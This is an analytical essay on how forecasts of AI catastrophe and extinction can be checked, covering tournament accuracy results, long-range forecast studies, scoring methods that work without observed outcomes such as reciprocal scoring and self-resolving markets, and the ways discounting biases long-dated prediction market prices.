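Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, which puts questions about dollars, tonnes and percentages on one scale. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

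Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which on a normal curve is enough to beat roughly 84% of individuals. Medians help because overestimates and underestimates offset each other, so they don't help much when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as participants did on AI.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. That makes the rules hard to beat over short periods. They are not a useful standard for forecasts of extinction, because a forecaster who predicts every year that humanity will survive is right until extinction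 happens, however high the risk is.

### What 38 questions can show about 2100

The institute then checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Adopting the views of the best forecasters would not settle the argument about AI, because they disagree about as much as everyone else.

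This result could mean that short-run skill is unrelated to judgement about 2100, or that 38 questions measure skill too poorly to reveal a connection. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds, as Bosse's simulations did, that even 100 questions are too few to identify the best forecasters reliably. If all 38 outcomes were as unpredictable as coin tosses, a forecaster who chose between 40% and 60% at random would beat a perfect forecaster, who would always say 50%, about 31% of the time.

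The real questions also overlapped, because all four AI outcomes depended on how quickly the same kind of AI improved. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between their forecasts. If they amount to one event that the tournament measured four times, the ratio is only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

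Luck in the accuracy scores also weakens their observed correlation with other beliefs. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores, the observed correlation will on average be half the true one. With 100 forecasters, a correlation must reach about 0.2 to be significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about half the time. The tournament's results therefore can't rule out a fairly strong connection between skill and views on risk.

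Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret. Many of the unlikely events on the list did not happen, so people who give low probabilities to everything would have scored well, and they would also have given low estimates of extinction. Their success would show only that 2022 to 2025 was fairly uneventful outside AI.

A forecaster's skill may also be limited to certain kinds of question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested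 AIs from about a year earlier on conditional questions, which count only if some other event happens first, they did significantly worse. Questions about 2100 differ from ordinary questions even more than those conditional questions did.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The best long-range test so far is small and concerns world politics. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years he asked how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

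Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions of medium difficulty, harder than predicting whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb but easier than naming the American president 25 years ahead. They chose slow-moving subjects and places where change was plausible. About 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved Yes within 25 years.

The table gives approximate average Brier scores, worked out from the trend lines that Tetlock and colleagues fitted to their results.

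| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Border changes, all forecasters | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders became less accurate as the time horizon lengthened, and accuracy declined about two and a half times as fast for borders. Even at 25 years, forecasters did a little better than someone would have done by knowing the 25-year rates in advance and stating them for every question. That person would have scored 0.105 on nuclear weapons and 0.174 on borders.

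A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well forecasters ranked the countries. In pairs of one country that became a nuclear power and one that did not, specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the first country the higher probability 97% of the time, and generalists' forecasts did so 89% of the time. Most of the questions may have been easy compared with those in other tournaments, according to the article.

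These results are good evidence against the claim that forecasting is always worthless beyond a few years, but much weaker evidence about who is good at it. Only three countries changed nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the two that appeared in both rounds counted twice. India had already exploded a device in 1974, so the question about India concerned a change of policy. Four people qualified as nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and most respondents finished the nuclear questions in about an hour. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, the specialists' advantage grew in a scenario where Iran acquired the bomb before 2022 and vanished in one where there was a nuclear war.

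Specialists did no better than anyone else on questions about borders. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, suggests that outsiders are at a disadvantage on nuclear proliferation because it is a technical subject. Forecasting an AI catastrophe involves largely technical questions, such as how soon a system will be able to design a pathogen, and political ones like those about border disputes, such as whether governments will restrain the system in time. If the pattern holds, AI experts deserve more trust on the technical questions than on the political ones.

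Tetlock and colleagues also expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers in their own field, because they have a career interest in its importance. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less than the others. Both groups' forecasts about borders were too low on average. The samples were tiny, however, and AI researchers could be different.

For extinction forecasts, the study's most serious limitation is its answer scale. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, from 0 to 100%, and were told to enter 0 for anything below 5%. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. The 2022 tournament's two medians for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, would both have been recorded as zero, hiding the disagreement between them.

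### Why most old forecasts cannot be graded

People have made long-range forecasts for centuries, but Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is difficult to learn much of value from studying their accuracy. He looked for earlier evaluations, collected old forecasts himself and commissioned a new study of them for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that relies on such forecasts.

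Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might include a chess program or a computer that did well only on IQ tests. Another from that year was that weather forecasts would become reliable between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for what counted as reliable. Others are precise, such as a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

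Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check if no one kept the right records. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The commissioned study found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15.

Hardly any of the old forecasters stated probabilities, so their calibration is hard to judge. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was perfectly calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. There is usually also no simple rule or rival forecaster to compare them with, so a long list of successes may only mean that the predictions were easy. Muehlhauser found that apparently no one had checked the results of even the most prominent forecasting exercises, which suggests that the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

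Modern tournaments have fixed most of this with written criteria, numerical probabilities, baselines and prizes. But they can't provide old results, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

### Predictions about 2025

Newer forecasting exercises cover AI in more detail, but over much shorter periods. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. The project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that, overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

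Accuracy varied widely among the predictions behind that average. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. One of the scenario's authors later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead.

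The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, because it considers computing power a less central measure of progress. This choice is reasonable, and it is unlikely to be self-serving because it lowers the scenario's score. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moves that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

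They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of these were easy. For example, the passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out, as the authors acknowledge. More importantly, 2025 was the ordinary part of the scenario, so accurate predictions about it are little evidence of whether AI research will speed itself up, and even less of what a superintelligence would do.

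A survey of 421 people is more useful for comparing forecasters, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The survey closed before most of 2025 had passed. The respondents were an unusual group, mostly early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

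| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well overall, with one overestimate and one underestimate, so forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. They were worse at predicting its effects. Many also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue.

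Epoch AI also split the respondents by when they expected machines to surpass people at everything. Those who said 2030 or earlier forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who said later (p = 0.39 for the difference). This matches the tournament's result, which came from different people and questions. It makes sense because someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks leave out most of what a job requires.

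Some public predictions for 2025 were much too bold. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the first as mostly false and the second as false. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the main predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four open or too early to grade.

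LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, may allow a more relevant test. Its fourth set of questions, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI's effect on AI research, because some experts believe that AI will improve itself at an explosive rate. When those questions resolve, they will begin to test what *AI 2027* predicts about that effect, which its grade for 2025 could not test.

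### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

The tournament's superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which may be why they also gave low estimates of its danger. Some participants cited slow progress as a reason for low risk, and that reason is weaker now.

Forecasters' conditional estimates partly support the argument. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If a forecaster accepts both figures, ignores scenarios between slow and rapid progress, and raises her estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her overall estimate of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. This substantial increase comes entirely from the difference between 2% and 10%, and no benchmark has tested either number.

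In a July 2025 biosecurity study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached a certain level of ability. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level no sooner than 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. By their own reasoning, these experts should have given a higher estimate of the current risk. The 1.5% figure is itself untested, because nobody has yet observed how much that ability changes the number of epidemics.

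The reply is that ability is different from harm. A gold medal at the olympiad shows that a machine can solve hard problems, but not whether it will resist being switched off, whether developers will notice in time, or how governments will respond. The 2025 survey supports this reply, since people who were nearly right about FrontierMath predicted about half the actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. But the underestimate of revenue also counts against the assumption that real-world effects must lag behind test scores.

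Different views about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap between the tournament's superforecasters and experts. Even when the institute told participants to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was only a sixth of the experts'. Most of the rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how capable AI would behave and whether people could control it, and none of the resolved questions was about that.

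The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Most of the AI questions again concern ability and the economy, such as research spending and the share of people in work. The direct question about harm, whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030, will also do little to show which group was right. The superforecasters' median was 0.01% and the experts' was 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens, the superforecasters will get the better score, but the odds that they were right rather than the experts will rise by only about a third of one per cent.

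## Scoring forecasts when the outcome may never be observed

Questions about 2100 will resolve too late to be useful, so researchers have looked for substitutes for the outcome to score forecasts against. All of these are other people's judgements, made at the same time as the forecast, a little later or decades later.

### Predicting another group's forecast

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a substitute for scoring forecasts against the outcome. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer that prediction is. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about 2100. The 2022 tournament used a version of this method for its distant questions.

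Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters who are rewarded only for matching each other's answers still have a reason to study the world, because that is the best way to predict what other careful people will say about it. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each wins a large prize if all three answers match, and otherwise nobody wins anything.

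If all three do the modelling and answer 500 million, none can gain by changing only their own answer, so 500 million is an equilibrium. But 100 million and 0 are also equilibria, and they take less work. To rule them out, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that the others know somebody does, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone believes hard work leads to the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the modelling to match Anna's answer.

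This argument holds even if 500 million is wrong. Suppose the usual models leave out engineered viruses and the true figure is 2 billion. The three answers still match, so all three people still win. Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version, in which each forecaster receives evidence that is right on average, so individual errors tend to cancel out. If everyone's evidence is too low by the same amount, the median will also be too low, and nobody could tell from the payments.

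Forecasters can agree on a number that none of them believes. Suppose everyone in both groups privately puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% but thinks everyone else puts it at 3%. Each person does best by entering 3%, so both medians are 3%, everyone gets a perfect score, and the result seems to confirm their mistaken beliefs about one another.

Karger and colleagues discuss four reasons a forecaster might not be honest or careful. She might expect the other group to be biased, she might know something they don't, she might prefer not to do the work, or she might have a friend in the other group to coordinate with. The researchers suggest choosing forecasters with a reputation for accuracy, having judges rate written explanations, and keeping group membership anonymous.

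The proposed remedy for private knowledge is to use large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows the fact should use it. But if the fact concerns, say, an AI company's unreleased model, and each person has only a 0.1% chance of learning it, the other group will miss it about 95% of the time, and a forecaster who wants the prize should ignore it.

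### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. The prizes went to the most accurate forecasters in one group, to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters in another, and to the winners of a lottery in the third. Separately, 17 superforecasters competed on accuracy.

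For each quantity, participants gave a central forecast and four other percentiles to show how uncertain they were. The table gives the median error in each group, on a scale where the lottery group's average is zero and one unit is that group's standard deviation. Lower values mean smaller errors.

| Basis for the prizes | People | Error of central forecast | Error across all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
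|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Real outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring on real outcomes (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both clearly beat the lottery. Across all five percentiles, though, scoring on real outcomes was slightly better (p = 0.03). These results are good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder and forecast better over a few weeks.

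The experiment is weaker evidence about AI forecasts, because participants had little idea what the superforecasters thought. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the median forecast was about 122,000 among people offered a prize for matching the superforecasters and 118,000 among those scored on real outcomes, while the superforecasters' median was 75,000. Participants apparently made their best estimates, as the theory recommends. People forecasting extinction from AI could instead look up what superforecasters said in 2022. The superforecasters in the experiment were also competing on real outcomes, so it did not test a system in which forecasters are scored only against each other.

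In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They made a baseline forecast and then estimated deaths under 11 individual policies and two combinations of policies. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government never adopted, so each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between their estimates and the other team's median.

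The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation between their estimates of lives saved was 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for a smaller set of policies in 2021. Their combined estimate was highest for a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order used together, at more than 40,000 lives saved in 2020. Later research by others supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of contact tracing, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy.

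The baseline forecasts are easier to check, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and forecasters typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. Almost 317,000 people had died that year by 29 September. Forecasters scored on real outcomes might have made the same mistake, but it would have lowered their scores. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams that give the same wrong forecast can still earn their full bonuses.

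In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated that their forecasts differed from their true beliefs by only 15% on average. Seven of the 19 also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The temptation to misreport is presumably stronger on AI, where a forecaster's belief might be ten times the median she expects.

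Skill at predicting other people's forecasts is also hard to interpret. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at it tended to give lower estimates of risk. If the skill reflects good general judgement, this is a reason to lower one's own estimate. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a low estimate would predict a group with a low median well without knowing more about AI.

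### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market could also pay traders according to its own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) warns that such a market is a bubble, because nothing outside the trading gives the contracts any value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers decided to settle the contracts at the final prices. The prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but this doesn't show that settling at the final price works, because the traders had expected the replication results to determine their payments.

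Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with her own private evidence and states a probability.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, α.
3. The last trader's report, r, takes the place of the outcome.
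4. The last k traders receive a flat fee, and everyone before them receives a payment for moving the market's forecast towards r.

If a trader changes the forecast from p to q, her payment is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A forecaster's score is the logarithmic score of her forecast minus that of the previous one, averaged as if the event had probability r. In an ordinary market, r would be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

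Suppose a market starts at 50%, and three traders, Ada, Ben and Cleo, each see one piece of evidence with a two in three chance of pointing to the right answer. Evidence for Yes doubles the odds of Yes, and evidence for No halves them. Ada's evidence points to Yes, so she reports 67%. Ben's does too, so he reports 80%. Cleo reports last and gets the flat fee. She will report 89% if her evidence points to Yes and 67% if it points to No.

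| | If Cleo reports 89% | If Cleo reports 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (moved it from 50% to 67%) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Ben (moved it from 67% to 80%) | 0.11 | −0.05 |

When Ben reports, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Cleo's evidence will point to Yes, so he expects a payment of 0.044 for reporting honestly. If he instead reported 50%, as if his evidence pointed to No, Cleo would believe him and lower her report too. His expected payment would then be slightly lower, at 0.036.

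Paying a trader according to the next trader's report does not always reward honesty. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first trader's evidence could support a forecast of either 49% or 99%, and the next trader knows almost nothing. The first trader's evidence supports 49%, but she reports 99%, and the next trader believes her and also reports about 99%. The lie earns her about 0.64, whereas honesty would have earned almost nothing.

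Their solution is to put enough traders between a forecaster and the final report that the traders' independent evidence outweighs anything she says. They give a formula for a safe value of k, which requires six later traders for evidence like Ada's and Ben's but more than a million for the evidence in the 49% or 99% example. The formula is cautious, so fewer might be enough, but an organiser would have to know a lot about the traders' evidence to choose k.

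Ending the market at random gives the final trader a reason to be careful, because she doesn't know she is last when she reports. With k = 6 and α = 2%, a market lasts for 50 reports on average. Any trader has an 89% chance that at least six others will follow her, in which case her payment depends on her report. The final trader gets only the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under five assumptions:

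- Traders are rational and want to maximise their expected payment, and they all know this about one another.
- Before seeing any evidence, they agree on how likely the event is and on what each piece of evidence would mean.
- Different evidence leads a trader to a different probability.
- Once the true outcome is given, one trader's evidence provides no information about another's.
- Everyone has at least slightly useful evidence, and nobody's evidence is decisive.

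Forecasters of AI catastrophe clearly don't meet the second assumption, since superforecasters and AI experts remained far apart after four months of discussion. They probably don't meet the fourth either, because many of them read the same papers. If Ada and Ben had relied on the same report, for example, the evidence would support 67%, but they would have pushed the forecast to 80%. Cleo would then start from 80% and reward them for their shared mistake.

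In another equilibrium, traders keep repeating the opening forecast. They earn nothing because the forecast never moves, so honest reporting is more attractive. Srinivasan and colleagues offer proofs but no experimental data, and they call empirical tests the most important next step. They also note that experiments with related methods have had mixed results.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, an older method published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Suppose 30% of a group say that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but everyone predicted 20%. A Yes then scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and a No scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the group's answers.

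People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so someone who believes Yes will usually expect more Yes answers than someone who believes No. They therefore expect their own answer to be more common than others predict, which gives them a reason to state it. Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Frank and colleagues (2017) in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But the method rewards honest answers even when the whole group is wrong.

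### Leaving the answer to a later panel

Forecasters could instead predict the best estimate that a better-informed panel, called a resolution council, will give on a set date. The organiser then scores the forecasts against the council's estimate. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, suggests this method for forecasting how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The government probably won't publish the figure, but by 2040 a council could examine budgets, chip purchases and data centres that nobody can see today.

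A council can also settle what would have happened if someone had run a test. For Metaculus' question about weakly general AI, it could judge whether an existing system would explore all the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* if a company tried to make it do so. Forecasters would then no longer have to predict whether any company will try.

A council would have much less information for resolving some other questions. One question on the same list is how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. According to the list, a council could resolve this but "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". The council would probably have to publish a probability. A forecaster who thinks it is equally likely to publish 2% or 20% would then get the best expected Brier score by entering 11%, even though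 she is sure the council won't publish that figure.

Waiting for a council that meets in 2100 also takes as long as waiting for the outcome. An organiser could shorten the wait by appointing a new panel every year and paying each one according to how close its forecast is to the next panel's. For example, if the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, each panel could receive $100 minus $1 times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between its forecast and the next panel's.

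| Panel | Its forecast | Next panel's forecast | Payment a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 8% | $91 |
| 2027 | 8% | 6% | $96 |
| 2028 | 6% | 6% | $100 |

In a chain of yearly panels from 2026 to 2099, each panel is paid for predicting the next panel's forecast, except the last, whose payment depends on what has happened by 2100. Each panel waits one year, although the question runs for 74. In principle, the real outcome still affects the first forecast through this chain. If every panel is rational and honest, the best forecast of next year's forecast is also the best forecast of the outcome.

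An error can travel back along the chain in the same way. Suppose the evidence supports 10%, but everyone expects the government to pack the 2036 panel with optimists who will say 3%. The 2035 panel then earns the most by saying 3%, because it would lose $49 by saying 10%, and the same reasoning applies to every panel before it.

Honest panels would reduce the error but not eliminate it. If each panel gives 10% weight to its own view of the evidence and 90% to what it expects the next panel to say, the 2036 panel's seven-point error shrinks by a tenth with each step back. After ten steps, about 2.4 points (0.9¹⁰ × 7) would remain, and the 2026 panel would say 7.6%.

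For extinction, the last payment causes a further problem. If the 2099 panel is paid only when people survive, it does best by saying 0%. The 2098 panel can foresee this and should also say 0%, and the same reasoning applies to every panel back to 2026. An organiser could avoid this by having a final council judge how high the risk had been, but the last payment would then depend on another opinion.

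### Predicting opinion instead of the world

All of these methods can be criticised for rewarding people who predict opinions rather than the world. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance that AI would reach the score it in fact reached on the mathematics benchmark MATH. A participant who gave 90% would have had a Brier score of 0.01 on the real outcome, compared with 0.82 for someone who gave 9.3%. If the organiser had scored both against the superforecasters' figure, the first participant's squared error would have been 0.65 and the second's would have been zero.

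She would have done better under some methods than others. In a self-resolving market, she could have moved the forecast and been paid well if later traders had found her evidence convincing. A council meeting in 2025 could have looked up the score. The objection is therefore weakest when the people whose judgement counts will be able to see what happened, and strongest for reciprocal scoring of questions about 2100.

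Some proponents accept part of the objection. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores based on real outcomes the gold standard and scores based on other people's forecasts a silver standard. They advise trusting the silver standard only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or helps predict facts that people can check. They would also use the two together. For a scenario in which AI badly disrupts office work by 2040, forecasters would answer nearer-term questions about early warning signs, which can be scored against real outcomes, and would also predict one another's views of 2040.

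Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues, more optimistically, that if all forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is a natural Schelling point. This is plausible for the price of oil in three weeks, because everyone can find the current price and the truth is unlikely to be far from it. It is less plausible for questions about 2100, because the truth is much harder to find than the tournament's published medians, which could become the Schelling point instead.

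The statistical checks that Karger and colleagues recommend have a similar limit. They can show that reciprocal scoring works over weeks or years, but applying that result to forecasts about 2100 requires assuming that the same skill still matters.

A better defence is that distant forecasts would otherwise go unscored. In the 2021 experiment, the lottery group spent the least time and made the worst forecasts, so a reciprocal prize is probably better than no prize for accuracy. But it would be a mistake to use one to settle the dispute between the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the AI experts' 3%, because forecasters would earn the most by entering a figure close to that of whichever group the organiser chose as the reference.

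## How waiting and extinction distort the price of a contract

Real-money markets avoid the main weakness of these scoring methods, because an event contract pays according to what happens in the world. But traders have to put up money and wait for the outcome, and on a question about 2050, the wait alone can make the price differ from the probability. On a question about extinction, traders who correctly bet that it will happen can't spend their winnings.

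### When a trader does nothing

Suppose a contract costs q dollars and pays $1 in T years if an event happens. A trader believes the event has probability p. She is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average return. She could earn interest at a rate r elsewhere, but the exchange pays no interest on her stake. To her, a dollar due in T years is worth the discount factor, d = 1/(1 + r)^T, today.

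A YES share gives her an expected payment of p in T years, worth p·d today, so she buys YES only if q is below p·d. A NO share costs 1 − q and is worth (1 − p)·d today, so she buys NO only if q is above 1 − (1 − p)·d. At any price between those limits, she leaves her money in the bank.

The table shows the limits for a trader who thinks the event has a 10% chance and can earn 4% a year. The 24-year row roughly matches the wait from 2026 to 2050.

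| Wait | Discount factor | She buys YES below | She buys NO above | Disagreement needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.96 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 4 points |
| 5 years | 0.82 | 8.2% | 26.0% | 22 points |
| 10 years | 0.68 | 6.8% | 39.2% | 48 points |
| 24 years | 0.39 | 3.9% | 64.9% | No trade possible |

With a 24-year wait, she does not trade at any price between about 4% and 65%. The gap between these two prices is always 1 − d, whatever she believes. Even someone certain that the event will not happen would buy NO only above 61%. People who know that a price of 30% is absurdly high therefore have no financial reason to correct it.

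The last column of the table gives the smallest difference in beliefs at which two such traders would deal with each other, (1 + r)^T − 1. Together they lock up $1, and the winner gets $1 back, but at 4% interest that dollar would grow to $2.56 in the bank over 24 years. Even if one trader is certain of Yes and the other of No, they expect to collect only $2 between them. At that interest rate, no two traders who plan to hold their shares to the end would deal more than about 17.7 years ahead.

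A milder form of the problem affects contracts that resolve within a year. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a blog post, notes that hopeless candidates in American elections can trade at 4 or 5 cents early on. Someone who bets against them earns at most 4% to 5% over the year, and a savings account pays about as much with less risk.

A reader can't recover traders' beliefs by dividing a price by d, because a price inside the gap is compatible with many beliefs. Traders also differ in r, and the right r may depend on the contract. *The cost of capital in a prediction market* (Grant, Johnstone and Kwon, 2019) analyses how the return a bettor requires changes with the probability of winning.

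### Why prices drift towards 50%

Discounting can also push prices in a particular direction. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, examine which beliefs keep a trader out of the market at a given price. Suppose the price is 80% and a trader wants a 10% return for waiting. She buys YES only if she believes the probability is above 88%, and NO only if she believes it is below 78%. She therefore stays out if she thinks the price is up to eight points too low or up to two points too high.

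If beliefs cluster around a single peak, the market loses more buyers of YES than buyers of NO, and the price falls. At a price of 20%, traders who put the probability between 12% and 22% stay out. Most of them would have bought NO, so the price rises instead. Economists call this a favourite–longshot bias, in which contracts on likely events are too cheap and contracts on unlikely ones are too expensive.

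Page and Clemen tested this with 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, a betting exchange. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias toward 50% was stronger when more than 100 days remained. In the later half of the data, buying YES above 50% and NO below it returned 9.55% on average before discounting. A trader with a discount rate of 25% would have gained nothing.

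These results support the theory, though not all of them fit it. If savings earn 5% a year, nobody seeking a profit should trade above 95% or below 5% with a year to go, but people did. Page and Clemen suggest some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the published price. Both motives are plausible in markets on AI doom, where a price can become a headline. The bias also persisted even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000. Page and Clemen think the rate may have been too low for skilled traders, since someone who expects to make 2% on each short-term bet can earn more than 10% from five in a row.

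Traders' beliefs could also cause the bias, apart from any discounting. Burgi, Deng and Whelan studied Kalshi and found that modest disagreement among traders, plus a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities, is enough to reproduce the bias there. The cause matters for a contract on 2050, because interest payments could fix a bias that comes from waiting but would not stop traders from overrating long shots.

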